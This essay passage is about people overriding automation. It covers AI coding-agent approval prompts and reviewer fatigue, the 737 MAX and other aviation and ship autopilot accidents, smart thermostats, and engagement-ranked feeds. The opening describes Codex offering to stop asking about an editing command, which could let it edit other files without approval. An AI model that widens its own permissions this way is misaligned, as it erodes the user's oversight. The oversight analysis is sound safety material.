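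Longer prompts have the opposite problem. In one example, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file. Codex asked the user to approve a script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement, and searched the file for both words. It also offered not to ask again about the script's editing command. If the user had accepted, Codex could have used that command to edit other files without asking.

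We can't tell from these reports how much riskier it is to switch approval off, because people post about disasters but rarely about times when nothing went wrong without prompts, or when a prompt saved their files. Problems with user review were not the most common cause. Zhong and colleagues found that mistakes by the AI model contributed to the incidents in 168 reports, and failures in the software that runs the agent and enforces its limits contributed to those in 218. But the reports show that approval can fail even when nobody carelessly clicks "yes", because the user may never see a prompt or may learn nothing useful from it.

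### How asking more often can let more danger through

It may seem safest to ask about everything, since an unnecessary prompt costs only a few seconds. But if each prompt also uses up some of the user's attention, a prompt about a harmless action makes it more likely that the user will miss a dangerous one later. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simple model of a tiring reviewer to work out the consequences:

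r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − capacity))

Here r is the reviewer's reliability, the probability that the reviewer catches a dangerous action when prompted about it. The load is the number of prompts so far, and the capacity is how many the reviewer can handle before getting tired. If the capacity is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 prompts. Each further prompt lowers the reliability by 0.02, so at the 50th prompt it is 1 − 0.02 × 25 = 0.5. It reaches 0.2 at the 65th prompt and stays there.

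Suppose a system asks only about risky actions, and its 25th prompt is about a command that would delete a database. The reviewer is certain to stop the command. If the system had also asked about 25 harmless actions first, the command would have been the 50th prompt, and the reviewer would have had only an even chance of stopping it.

Turan simulated this with 125 actions, having labelled 83 of them as dangerous. An automated guard gave each action a risk score, sent those above a threshold to the reviewer, and let the others go ahead. A dangerous action could get through either because the guard scored it too low or because the reviewer was too tired to catch it. Lowering the threshold meant that the guard let fewer dangerous actions through but the tired reviewer missed more.

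With a capacity of 25, asking about all 125 actions let through 57% of the dangerous ones. Asking about only 80 of the actions (64%) let through 42% of the dangerous ones. By the formula, the reviewer's average reliability is about 0.65 over 80 prompts but about 0.48 over 125. The higher reliability more than made up for the dangerous actions that the guard allowed without asking.

| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions to ask about for the best result | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through when asking about everything |
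|---|---|---|---|
| 10 prompts | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 prompts | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 prompts | 72% | 22% | 39% |

This is a simulation with no human reviewers. Turan chose the shape of the fatigue curve and acknowledges that the result follows from assuming people become less reliable as prompts accumulate. The exact percentages also depend on how well the guard ranks the actions, and Turan deliberately included many hard cases. The best share of actions to ask people about would differ for another guard or set of actions.

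Turan also acknowledges that real reviewers make mistakes even when they are fresh, and Anthropic's experiment suggests that this matters a great deal. In Turan's model, a fresh reviewer catches everything and the most exhausted reviewer catches 20%, but the testers in the experiment blocked only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. After 50 prompts, the testers blocked about 5%, while reliability in the model with a capacity of 25 is still nearly 50%.

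Developers protecting their own work may well do better than the testers. But if their reliability is near 17%, asking them fewer questions will not be enough, because they will approve most dangerous actions even when they aren't tired. Designers would also need protections that don't depend on someone reading a prompt, such as fixed rules about what the agent may never do.

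## Accidents in which crew and automation worked against each other

A fixed rule protects people who have stopped reading prompts, but it can also take effect when it shouldn't. Until someone stops it, there is a goal conflict, because the system is working towards a result that the user is trying to prevent. This is a nuisance in an office, but in an aircraft or a ship, the crew and the automation can use up the machine's whole range of movement cancelling each other out.

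An aircraft's tail has two parts that raise or lower the nose. Pilots move the elevator, a hinged flap, by pushing or pulling the control column. The stabiliser, in front of the elevator, is a larger surface that a motor tilts more slowly. Tilting it is called trimming, and pilots normally trim so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling. Suppose the autopilot is set to climb while the pilot is trying to descend. The pilot pushes the column, the aircraft drops below the autopilot's target path, and the autopilot trims the nose up. The pilot pushes harder, and the autopilot trims further. If a full push can cancel ten steps of trim, the aircraft may still be flying almost normally after ten steps, but an eleventh will raise the nose and the pilot won't be able to push any further to stop it.

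### Lion Air flight 610

Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliners crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people. The first, Lion Air flight 610, crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018. The most detailed account is the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made its nose tend to rise when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was high. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls, or loses lift. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which trimmed the nose down when the angle was high. Boeing intended MCAS to satisfy a rule about how the controls must feel near a stall, and to make the MAX handle enough like its predecessor that pilots would not need simulator training.

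MCAS operated only when the pilots were flying by hand and had retracted the flaps, which extend from the wings to give extra lift at low speed. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight. Engineers had replaced the left sensor on Lion Air's aircraft the day before the crash. MCAS was using the replacement, which read about 21° too high, most likely because a repair company had miscalibrated it.

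As the aircraft left the runway, the captain's control column began to shake, a stall warning. It kept shaking for most of the flight. The captain's and first officer's instruments showed different speeds and heights. About two minutes after take-off, the crew retracted the flaps, and MCAS trimmed the nose down for ten seconds.

The captain pulled back on the column in less than two seconds. On a 737, this normally cuts off any electric trim that is pushing the nose down. Boeing had disabled this cutoff whenever MCAS was active, because MCAS was supposed to work while the pilot was pulling. Barshi, Degani and colleagues point out in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* that pulling back would stop the autopilot from trimming the nose down but would not stop MCAS. Pilots who didn't know which of the two was moving the stabiliser therefore could not predict whether pulling would help.

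The captain then used a thumb switch to trim the nose back up, which stopped MCAS but also reset it. Boeing had assumed that pilots would hold the switch until the aircraft was fully back in balance, so MCAS would trim the nose down again if the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds after they let go. If a pilot reversed only three-quarters of each command, the nose would be trimmed further down after every cycle. KNKT notes that pilots could have avoided this cycle by not using the thumb switch, because MCAS would not then have reset.

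The crew soon extended the flaps again for almost two minutes, and MCAS stopped. Barshi and colleagues think the flight could have landed safely if the flaps had stayed out. But the crew retracted them, and the cockpit recording contains no discussion of doing so. MCAS then activated more than 20 times over the next six minutes. The captain kept trimming the nose back up and held the aircraft near 5,000 feet. He never said he was doing this, and the first officer, who was busy with a checklist for unreliable airspeed, may not have known.

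Then the captain asked the first officer to take the controls. The trim setting was 5.4 units, and a lower number means more nose-down trim. The flight recorder shows what happened after the first officer replied that he had control:

| Seconds since his reply | Nose-down trim by MCAS | Nose-up trim by the first officer | Lowest trim setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 seconds | 1 second | 3.4 |
| 21 | 3 seconds | 5 seconds | 2.9 |
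| 33 | 8 seconds | 2 seconds | 1.3 |
| 49 | 4 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.3 |

By the last of these, the aircraft was falling at more than 10,000 feet per minute. The force on the column reached 103 pounds, above the 75 pounds that US rules allow for a short effort with both hands. All 189 people on board died.

The evening before, another crew had survived the same fault on the same aircraft. An off-duty pilot travelling in the cockpit warned them that the aircraft was diving. After 3 minutes and 40 seconds, during which MCAS activated 12 times, the captain found the remedy, a pair of switches that disconnect the stabiliser's motor. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. The captain did not mention the runaway trim or the switches in his entry in the aircraft's log.

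### What Boeing told pilots and what it assumed

Neither Lion Air crew had heard of MCAS. In 2016, Boeing proposed leaving it out of the pilots' manual and the training on how the MAX differed from older 737s, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed. Boeing reasoned that MCAS worked in the background, that crews should not encounter it in normal flight, and that existing procedures would deal with a malfunction. KNKT concluded that leaving MCAS out of the manual and training made the problem harder to diagnose.

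The existing procedure, which pilots were supposed to know by heart, was for a "runaway stabiliser". But a typical runaway is continuous, whereas MCAS stopped whenever the pilots trimmed and started again five seconds after they let go. The shaking column may also have drowned out the noise of the trim wheel, which spins beside the pilots when the stabiliser moves.

Boeing's safety assessment followed FAA guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds to a change in the aircraft's flight. The Lion Air captain pulled back on the column that quickly, but he didn't use the trim switch until MCAS had run for ten seconds on its first activation and eight seconds on its second. KNKT thinks this was understandable, since the pilots were reacting to a growing force on the column and didn't know MCAS existed.

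Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", the second-lowest of four grades of severity. At that grade, Boeing did not have to analyse in detail how a failure might arise, and MCAS could rely on a single sensor. The original design let MCAS move the stabiliser by at most 0.6°. Boeing later raised this to 2.5°, so two uncorrected activations would have been enough to reach the nose-down limit. Engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed that pilots would fully reverse each one.

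The simulator tests made the problem easier to recognise than it was in the air. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing simulated the movement of the stabiliser but not the faulty sensor that might cause it. The test pilots therefore faced a moving trim wheel and a dropping nose, without a shaking control column or conflicting instruments.

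### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

After the first crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on how to respond to this kind of failure, so the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, probably knew more than the Lion Air pilots had. Shortly after lift-off, the aircraft's left sensor read 59° higher than the right one. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS trimmed the nose down for nine seconds. The captain reversed part of this, and MCAS trimmed again five seconds after he stopped. He fully reversed the second command, but the aircraft was still out of balance from the first.

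The pilots then discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them. This was the right remedy for MCAS, but it also disabled their electric trim while the nose was still trimmed down, so they had to keep pulling back to stay level. They could now move the stabiliser only by turning the trim wheel by hand, and the first officer reported that this wasn't working. The engines had stayed at take-off thrust throughout, and according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, the crew found it harder and eventually impossible to oppose the nose-down trim.

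About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder logged two brief nose-up commands from the thumb switches, so the crew had probably turned the motor back on. Five seconds later, MCAS trimmed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died. In their final report in 2022, Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS and the faulty sensor reading, but the NTSB objected that they had not properly examined the crew's performance.

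Boeing redesigned MCAS so that it turns on only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and never trims so far that pilots cannot overcome it with the column.

### China Airlines flight 140

In Nagoya in 1994, the pilots of China Airlines flight 140, an Airbus A300, fought the autopilot. *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, 1996), the official Japanese account, reports that the first officer accidentally triggered the go-around lever while flying the approach manually. This selected the mode used to abandon a landing and climb away. Thrust increased, and the aircraft rose above its path to the runway.

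The crew still wanted to land. They switched on the autopilots without leaving go-around mode, and the captain told the first officer to push the nose down. He kept pushing although the control wheel strongly resisted. The autopilots responded to the descent by trimming the nose up, until the stabiliser reached its limit. No alarm warned the crew that the trim and the elevator were working against each other.

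As the angle of attack grew, a safety function called alpha floor then automatically increased the thrust to prevent a stall. With the stabiliser fully nose-up, the extra thrust raised the nose further. The captain, who had taken over by then, decided to abandon the landing after all. The aircraft climbed steeply, stalled and crashed, killing 264 of the 271 people on board, according to the Aviation Safety Network.

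A hard push on the controls disconnects the autopilot on many aircraft, but it did not do so on this A300-600R in go-around mode. Pilots had reported three similar incidents with the model by 1991, and in 1993 Airbus offered a modification that would disconnect the autopilot if the pilot pushed hard enough above 400 feet. Airbus recommended the modification but did not make it mandatory, and China Airlines had not yet installed it. The manual warned about pushing against the autopilot, but the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission found its descriptions unclear. The commission also doubted that training could fully prepare crews for rarely used functions, since people think less clearly in an emergency. It asked for the design to be reviewed with this in mind.

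### SAS flight 751

SAS flight 751, an MD-81, took off from Stockholm on 27 December 1991 with clear ice on its wings. The ice broke off and went into both rear engines, damaging their fans. The right engine began to surge, meaning the airflow through it repeatedly broke down, with loud bangs. Reducing thrust can stop a surge, and the captain pulled the throttle back a little. Software called Automatic Thrust Restoration then increased the thrust again.

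The manufacturer had provided this function for take-offs in which pilots reduce thrust to limit noise. If an engine failed during such a take-off, the software would restore full power to help the aircraft keep climbing. On this flight, it added power to engines that needed less. Both engines failed within about 80 seconds of take-off, and the pilots glided to a field, where the aircraft broke apart. All 129 people on board survived.

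The Swedish investigators mainly blamed the airline's inadequate procedures for finding and removing ice. They listed the software as a contributing cause, along with the pilots' lack of training in recognising and stopping a surge. Nobody at SAS had known the function existed. The pilots at Nagoya could feel the wheel resisting them, but the SAS crew did not notice that the software had undone their command.

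### Two ships on autopilot

Ships give their crews more time to react than aircraft do, but perhaps less than one would think. On the night of 21 June 2024, the New Zealand ferry *Aratere* was leaving Picton with 48 people on board when it ran aground, less than two and a half minutes after a master on the bridge pressed a button. The Transport Accident Investigation Commission's *Maritime inquiry MO-2024-204* (2026) reconstructs the accident.

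The autopilot followed a programmed route but waited for someone to press "execute" before each turn. The master, who was refamiliarising himself with the ship, pressed it to make a turn of 3° to starboard (the right). But the ship had passed that turning point 36 seconds earlier, and the autopilot had automatically moved on to the next programmed turn, which was 34°. It began to steer the ship towards the shore.

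Another master noticed after 31 seconds and told the helmsman to take over and steer hard to port. The helmsman pressed the takeover button and turned the wheel, but the autopilot kept control. An officer ran over and pressed the same button, and the second master tried at another console, but neither succeeded.

The ferry had received a new steering control system three weeks earlier. With the old one, a crew member could take control whatever position the wheel was in. The new one allowed a takeover only if the rudder angle set at the wheel was within 2° of the angle the autopilot was commanding. The crew could force a transfer to the wheel by holding the button down for five seconds, but neither they nor the ferry company knew this, and the console didn't show why a takeover had failed.

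Matching the angles makes sense because the rudder might otherwise swing suddenly during a handover. The crew usually matched them anyway as good practice, so the button had worked on earlier voyages. But a crew member who urgently wants to stop a turn will set a very different angle from the autopilot's, so the rule was most likely to block a takeover when the crew most needed one.

The bridge also had two small tillers that overrode all other steering commands. The crew engaged them about a minute after noticing the turn, and the rudders responded, but the ship was already too close to the shore. It ran aground some 40 seconds later, without injuring anyone. The Transport Accident Investigation Commission thinks training on the new system would very likely have prevented the grounding. Instead, a technician had given one master an informal five-minute handover, which he passed on to others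 when he could. Managers had regarded the new system as a like-for-like replacement and never compared how the old and new systems worked in use.

The commission also blamed the crew's teamwork, because they had not held a proper briefing before departure and nobody was clearly checking the steering commands. But the design remained a problem even after the crew had learned about it. In July 2025, the crew took over from the autopilot but gained control of only one rudder, while the autopilot kept the other. The manufacturer then widened the permitted difference from 2° to 15° and added a status message to the console.

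HMNZS *Manawanui*, a New Zealand navy survey ship, hit a reef off Samoa on 5 October 2024 because its crew did not realise that the autopilot was on. When the ship did not turn as commanded, they concluded that its thrusters had failed, while the autopilot held it on a course towards land. The navy's court of inquiry noted that the standard procedure for a thruster failure should have led the crew to check whether the ship was under manual control. The ship caught fire and sank the next day, after all 75 people on board had escaped.

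The two crews needed different help. *Aratere*'s crew knew the autopilot was steering but could not take control from it. *Manawanui*'s crew could have switched the autopilot off but were trying to solve another problem.

### Overrides that crews could not find in time

A hidden mode contributed to all six accidents, meaning that the crew either did not know what state the system was in or did not know how that state would affect their commands. The Lion Air pilots had never heard of MCAS. The Ethiopian pilots probably had, but they could not get the aircraft back into balance. At Nagoya, the display showed go-around mode, but the crew did not understand what would happen if they pushed against it.

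In each case, the crew's first response was reasonable and would have worked on a slightly different machine. They pulled the column, pushed the wheel, reduced the thrust or pressed the takeover button. It was unclear who had authority because the same action sometimes overrode the automation and sometimes didn't. Another control, such as the cutout switches or the tillers, could usually have fixed the problem. But to find it, the crew first had to work out that the obvious response had failed and why, and most crews had only a minute or two.

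This makes three seconds look optimistic as a design assumption about how quickly pilots respond. It may be long enough for a pilot to make a practised movement after a familiar warning, but it is much too short to work out which of several systems is acting. The earlier Lion Air crew needed over 70 times as long, even with a third pilot helping. Drivers who have to take over from an automated car face a similar problem, often with less time.

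### Whether better feedback would have been enough

Donald Norman, a psychologist who studies design, argued in *The 'Problem' with Automation* (1990) that the problem is poor feedback, not too much automation. One of his examples was a Boeing 747 that lost power in one engine in 1985. The autopilot corrected for the uneven thrust without drawing attention to it. When it could no longer compensate and the captain disconnected it, the aircraft rolled over and fell more than 30,000 feet before he regained control.

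Norman asked readers to imagine that the first officer had been flying instead. A human colleague would have remarked that the aircraft kept pulling to one side and needed more and more correction. The captain could then have looked for the cause while there was plenty of time. Norman thought automation was at an awkward intermediate stage, capable enough to take over but not to handle every abnormality or to keep people informed about how well it was working. He wanted it to give such informal feedback continuously, rather than no feedback until an alarm sounded.

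Much of the later evidence supports him. At Nagoya, nothing warned directly that the stabiliser was approaching its limit. *Aratere*'s console did not show why the takeover was refused, and even a light showing that the autopilot was on might have saved *Manawanui* if someone had noticed it. Barshi and colleagues suggest that a prominent display of the active mode, an alert or better training could have helped 737 MAX pilots predict what the trim would do.

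But more feedback doesn't help if the crew can't absorb it. The Lion Air pilots already had a shaking column, several warning messages and two sets of conflicting instruments. These were mostly about speed and height, so they drew the pilots' attention away from the trim. Norman could fairly reply that this was bad feedback, since he never asked for more alarms. His argument is harder to defend for the Ethiopian flight, whose crew seem to have identified the right switches and still crashed.

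Others argue that designers gave the automation authority it should not have had. Charles Billings, who studied cockpit automation at NASA, argued that pilots must be in command of a flight because they are responsible for its safety. By that standard, designers were wrong to let MCAS keep trimming against a pilot who was pulling back, whatever the display showed. After the Nagoya crash, the NTSB similarly recommended that the A300's autopilot disconnect whenever a pilot applied enough force to the controls, regardless of altitude or mode.

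The repairs after these accidents gave crews more authority over the automation as well as better feedback. Boeing limited what MCAS could do, let pilots overpower it with the column, and added training. Airlines had to install the modification that let A300 pilots disconnect the autopilot by pushing on the column. On *Aratere*, the manufacturer made it easier for the crew to take over and improved the display. Feedback seems most useful when a problem builds up slowly, as in Norman's 747. When the crew may have only seconds, their first natural movement has to work, even if they don't yet know what has gone wrong.

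### When automation should override people

Giving people the final say is not always safer, because people also make fatal mistakes. The case for letting automation override them is strongest when the danger is immediate, almost nobody would choose it deliberately, and a person may be unable to react in time.

Flight-envelope protection is the main example in airliners. The "envelope" is the range of speeds and angles in which an aircraft can fly safely. On Airbus models since the A320, computers normally block commands that would take the aircraft outside it, so a pilot who pulls the sidestick all the way back gets a steep angle but not a stall. Pilots can therefore use nearly all of the aircraft's capability without judging exactly where the limit is. In 2009, the captain of US Airways flight 1549 pulled fully back just before landing an A320 on the Hudson River, and the aircraft did not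 stall. All 155 people on board survived. However, investigators found that the software also weakened his last nose-up commands.

Later that year, an Air France A330 crashed into the Atlantic after ice blocked its speed sensors. The autopilot disconnected and the stall protection switched off because the computers no longer had reliable speed data. One pilot pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and kept pulling for most of the descent. All 228 people on board died. Working protection would have prevented this stall, but designing it to switch off was not obviously a mistake, because the alternative was to let software override the pilots based on bad data, as MCAS did.

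Fighter pilots can pass out in tight turns. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. Its designers' first priority was to do no harm, their second was to stay out of the pilot's way, and their third was to prevent collisions. The system therefore waits until almost the last moment, after an alert pilot would normally have acted, and the pilot can override it. The US Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots, including a student who lost consciousness over Arizona in 2016.

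The F-16's ground-collision avoidance system rarely conflicts with the pilot's goals, because pilots almost never intend to hit the ground. There was less reason to let MCAS override pilots, because it adjusted how the aircraft handled, and a pilot could have flown without it for a few minutes at little risk. MCAS also kept acting for as long as the false sensor reading lasted, whereas the F-16's system flies one short manoeuvre and returns control to the pilot.

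Even a well-justified automatic protection can cause harm when its sensor data is wrong. In 2008, a faulty unit on a Qantas A330 sent false angle-of-attack readings to the flight computers, which twice pitched the aircraft sharply down to prevent a stall that was not happening. More than 100 people were hurt, many of them because they were not wearing seat belts. The A330 had three sources for this measurement, compared with one for MCAS, but a software flaw still let the false readings through. The first time, the captain pulled back at once, and the aircraft was high enough for him to wait the two seconds or so before it responded.

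## Buildings, thermostats and feeds that override their users

People in a badly automated building usually face discomfort rather than danger, and they have weeks to respond instead of seconds. They complain, work around the system or stop using it. The cause of the conflict is often different too. Boeing and the pilots of its aircraft both wanted a safe flight, but a university that runs an office block, a power company that can adjust home thermostats and a company that sells advertising alongside videos all have goals of their own. Their systems can work against users even when every part does what the designers intended.

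### An office building that opened its own windows

Christoph Bartneck, a computer scientist at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, worked for many years in a building that controlled its climate automatically. The building had many types of sensor and could open windows, blow in cold air and move the blinds. It won architectural awards, but Bartneck had no control over his own office.

The window motors were loud, and the system adjusted the windows so often during meetings that people could not hear each other. Facility management did not answer their complaints, so a programmer on the team hacked into the system and restored manual control. Eventually the university opened the official controls to the building's occupants.

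The system may have managed the temperature and the air well, but its designers had not considered noise, so it was not built to leave the windows alone during a meeting. The occupants knew when a meeting was on but had no way to tell the system. Bartneck thinks withholding control leads people to invent workarounds, some of them dangerous. He also mentions drivers who attach weights to the steering wheel to defeat the sensor that checks for their hands.

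He doesn't conclude that users are always right. He may want fresh air while a colleague wants a warm office, and a building that is empty at the weekend should turn down the heating and switch off the lights. He also admits that people often wrongly believe they can do better than the machine, as his partner does when she turns the heating to maximum to warm the car faster.

When colleagues disagree, manual control favours whoever touched the switch last. Bartneck's account is one occupant's recollection, without measurements, and he doesn't mention whether the offices became more comfortable or used more energy once people could control them. His account is better evidence that people who can't override a system through its own controls may find another way to do it. The building's managers may then no longer know how it is running.

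### A thermostat that treated exceptions as habits

A home thermostat serves fewer people, but it can also be wrong about what they want. The Nest, which went on sale in October 2011 for $249, was the first mass-market thermostat in the United States to use machine learning. Its Auto-Schedule feature took about a week to build a first heating and cooling schedule from people's temperature adjustments, then kept adapting it. Another feature, Auto-Away, switched to a temperature the owner had chosen for an empty house if a motion sensor detected nobody for about two hours.

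For *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, Yang and Newman (2013) interviewed 23 people from 19 households that had bought a Nest learning thermostat. Ten of the households also kept a diary for three weeks. One man was happy with his Nest in February 2012 but by August was thinking of removing it. His pregnant daughter had come to stay and disliked the heat, so the family turned the temperature down for her. The Nest then added the change to its schedule, as if the family would want it every day. "I feel like I've lost control over it," he said. Another owner called the Nest "arrogant" because it would not stay at 75°F (24°C) for an evening.

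These people could change the temperature whenever they liked, but the Nest also used every adjustment as training data, just as clicking "junk" can both move an email and retrain the filter. It had no convenient way for them to mark a change as temporary.

Auto-Away could switch on while someone was home. A man working at home noticed that he was getting warm and found that the house had reached about 80°F (27°C). He turned the feature off, but for the next six hours he still walked past the thermostat once an hour so that it would detect him. A week later, the air conditioning ran all day while he was out. He regretted turning Auto-Away off, but left it off because he expected it to fail again. In four of the ten homes that kept diaries, Auto-Away also wasted energy by sometimes failing to switch on when everyone had gone out.

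The owners found workarounds that didn't involve hacking. One erased the whole schedule and then made no more than three changes a day, to limit what the Nest learned. Another set the schedule by hand because he didn't want the thermostat to learn from his family, who he thought set the temperature needlessly high or low. One household gave up on the Nest.

Most participants were nevertheless satisfied with the thermostat. They liked its design and being able to change the temperature from a phone, sometimes without getting out of bed. Nine people thought it remembered their settings well enough, while eight thought it learned badly. Many of the satisfied participants kept regular schedules, which made their past behavior a good guide to the next day. Nearly all the main users were men, and they tended to be technically skilled and keen on new gadgets. People less interested in thermostats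 might have put up with the mistakes instead of correcting them.

Many participants could not tell whether the Nest saved energy. In a paper on a later version of Auto-Schedule, Nest reports that the two features together cut peak-season energy use by 19.8% for cooling and 16.2% for heating. But the company compared them with a thermostat held constantly at the household's own 90th-percentile temperature, so someone who already turned the heating down at night would save less.

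Yang and Newman suggest "exception flagging", in which the thermostat learns from every change unless the user marks it as a one-off. This would have helped the man whose daughter was visiting, and it requires no extra effort on ordinary days. Yang and Newman acknowledge that people may not know at the time whether a change is an exception, and may not want to label it later.

### Thermostats that a power company can adjust

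An internet connection lets someone outside the house change the temperature as well. On hot afternoons, air conditioners can push electricity demand close to what the grid can supply. Power companies therefore pay households for permission to raise their thermostat settings for a few hours, an arrangement called demand response.

In June 2021, the Texas grid operator asked residents to set their thermostats to 78°F (26°C). Some residents found that theirs had already changed. According to KPRC 2's *Local residents say smart thermostats were controlled remotely* (2021), Karen Rogers learned why her family's home in Galveston was so hot from the thermostat's activity log, which recorded a "saving event" begun by the utility. EnergyHub ran the programme, Smart Savers Texas, and could raise settings by up to four degrees Fahrenheit. It raised settings from 2 p.m. to 5 p.m. on 16 June for a test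 that the utility CenterPoint carries out twice a year.

The television host Tucker Carlson told viewers that power companies were doing this without people's permission. *Tucker Carlson distorts Texas' smart thermostat energy conservation programs* (Mulder, 2021) found the claim false. Customers had accepted terms that allowed two to ten adjustments each summer. In return, they entered a draw for $5,000 towards their energy bills. They could cancel any adjustment, or leave the programme, from the thermostat or its app.

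Permission is a weak defence if people don't know they have given it. One Houston family "woke up sweating" after their thermostat went up to 78°F. The thermostat had come with a home security package, and Mulder could not find out why the family didn't know about the programme. Chuck DeVore, of the conservative Texas Public Policy Foundation, accepted that customers had to sign up but said few people read the small print.

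The override may not always have worked smoothly either. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram quotes an online commenter who claimed that during a winter freeze, every attempt to warm the house triggered another "energy savings event" that returned the setting to 58–60°F (14–16°C). If this one anonymous complaint is accurate, the family's override lasted only until the system acted again, much like the Lion Air captain's corrections with his trim switch.

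On 30 August 2022, Xcel Energy customers in Colorado were unable to override their thermostats for a few hours. The utility had declared an "energy emergency" when a power plant outage in Pueblo coincided with hot weather. Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* reports that the lockout affected 22,000 people. Tony Talarico found his partner's thermostat locked at 78 or 79°F, and some customers complained of indoor temperatures as high as 88°F (31°C). It isn't clear how many members of the thermostat programme escaped the lock, because Boston 25 News puts its total membership at 22,000 and KNSI's *22,000 Colorado Xcel Energy Customers Lose Control of Thermostat* (2022) puts it at about 45,600.

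These customers had joined the AC Rewards scheme, which paid $100 for enrolling and $25 a year after that. Xcel pointed out that the scheme was voluntary and that this was the first time in six years that members could not override an adjustment. Talarico said he had no idea that could happen. He had always been able to override such messages before.

How people behaved when they could refuse helps explain the lock. Guidehouse's *AC Rewards Program Evaluation* (2021), which Xcel commissioned, covers the summer of 2020, when the company adjusted thermostats 15 times for four or six hours at a time. In surveys after three of these events, an average of 20% of respondents said they had opted out. Among those who had known an event was happening, 44% said so. Some of them may have noticed the event only because they were already hot and went to the thermostat, so telling everyone in advance would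 not necessarily have raised the overall rate to 44%. But Xcel had an incentive to leave members unaware, since those who didn't notice an event couldn't cancel it, and Guidehouse still recommended better notice.

Before the lock, few members seem to have resented the scheme. In the same evaluation, 90% said they were likely to stay, and only about 4% left each year. Guidehouse sent a "placebo" survey on a day when Xcel had not adjusted the thermostats, and nearly half of respondents still reported a change in comfort.

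Power companies have a serious case for limiting overrides. CPS Energy in San Antonio told Mulder that it could save 128 megawatts by adjusting 150,000 thermostats, or less than a kilowatt per home. One household opting out makes no noticeable difference, but if most do, the grid loses the equivalent of a small power plant when it is most needed. Google says customers in its own thermostat programme cut demand by 75 megawatts during California's 2022 heat wave. A blackout would shut off everyone's air conditioning, including for people who never joined a programme.

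This is a better reason for locking thermostats occasionally than for surprising people with a lock. Xcel could have told members prominently, before they enrolled, that they would lose control for some hours in an emergency, though some would then have declined the $100. It could also have let people override the lock for a fee, so that someone with a sick relative at home could pay to cool the house.

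### How a feed ranks posts by predicted engagement

A thermostat's user at least sets a temperature. Most people who open a social media app never state a goal, so the company that runs it has to guess what to show them. The company usually earns its money from advertising, so it also wants to show them things that will keep them looking.

Social media users have far too many posts to sort through themselves. According to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* (2025), some 42 million daily users of Twitter, now X, produced about 400 million new posts a day, and each read only a few hundred. A typical recommender removes clearly illegal posts, selects candidates, ranks them for the user, and mixes in advertisements.

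To rank the candidates, the software predicts how likely the user is to respond to each one in various ways, such as liking it, replying to it or watching it to the end. It multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p is the predicted probability of one kind of response, and w is the weight the company gives it. In April 2023, Twitter's formula used ten kinds of response and weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like.

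Suppose a feed scores posts using only two weights, 1 for a like and 27 for a reply. The user has a 20% chance of liking a photograph of a friend's baby and a 1% chance of replying to it, so it scores 0.20 + 0.27 = 0.47. An infuriating political post has a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.05 + 1.08 = 1.13. The feed shows the political post first, although the user is four times as likely to like the photograph.

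### What people engage with and what they say they want

Economists distinguish between revealed preferences, which are what people choose, and stated preferences, which are what they say they want. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on Twitter. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users and had them install a browser extension. It collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based algorithm had chosen for each person and hid them from view. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated both sets of tweets, mixed together in random order.

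The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average tweet from the algorithm would be angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. The algorithm's picks were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, and they made readers feel worse about that side. Readers felt angrier, sadder and more anxious after reading them, but also a little happier.

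When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, participants slightly preferred the algorithm's choices to the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological ones by 0.18. Overall, the algorithm gave people what they said they wanted about as well as no ranking did, even though Twitter's internal experiments had found that it made people spend more time on the site.

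Milli and colleagues then built a third feed by reordering each person's roughly twenty tweets so that the ones they said they wanted came first. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, but almost all of the improvement came from showing fewer tweets by political opponents and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. People who get exactly what they ask for may therefore hear mostly from people who agree with them. The experiment could not show whether people would have welcomed civil posts from opponents, because each person had only about twenty tweets to choose from, half of them already selected for engagement.

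*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), a later study, offers an explanation for the gap. It surveyed 715 American users about their values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to identify the values in posts from accounts they followed. It compared the two with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order and −1 when their orders are reversed. The correlation between people's own values and those in the posts was 0.30, so people tended to follow accounts that shared their values. But the correlation between people's own values and those the algorithm promoted from among the same posts was −0.15. This second correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, for whom it was slightly positive in a repeat of the study.

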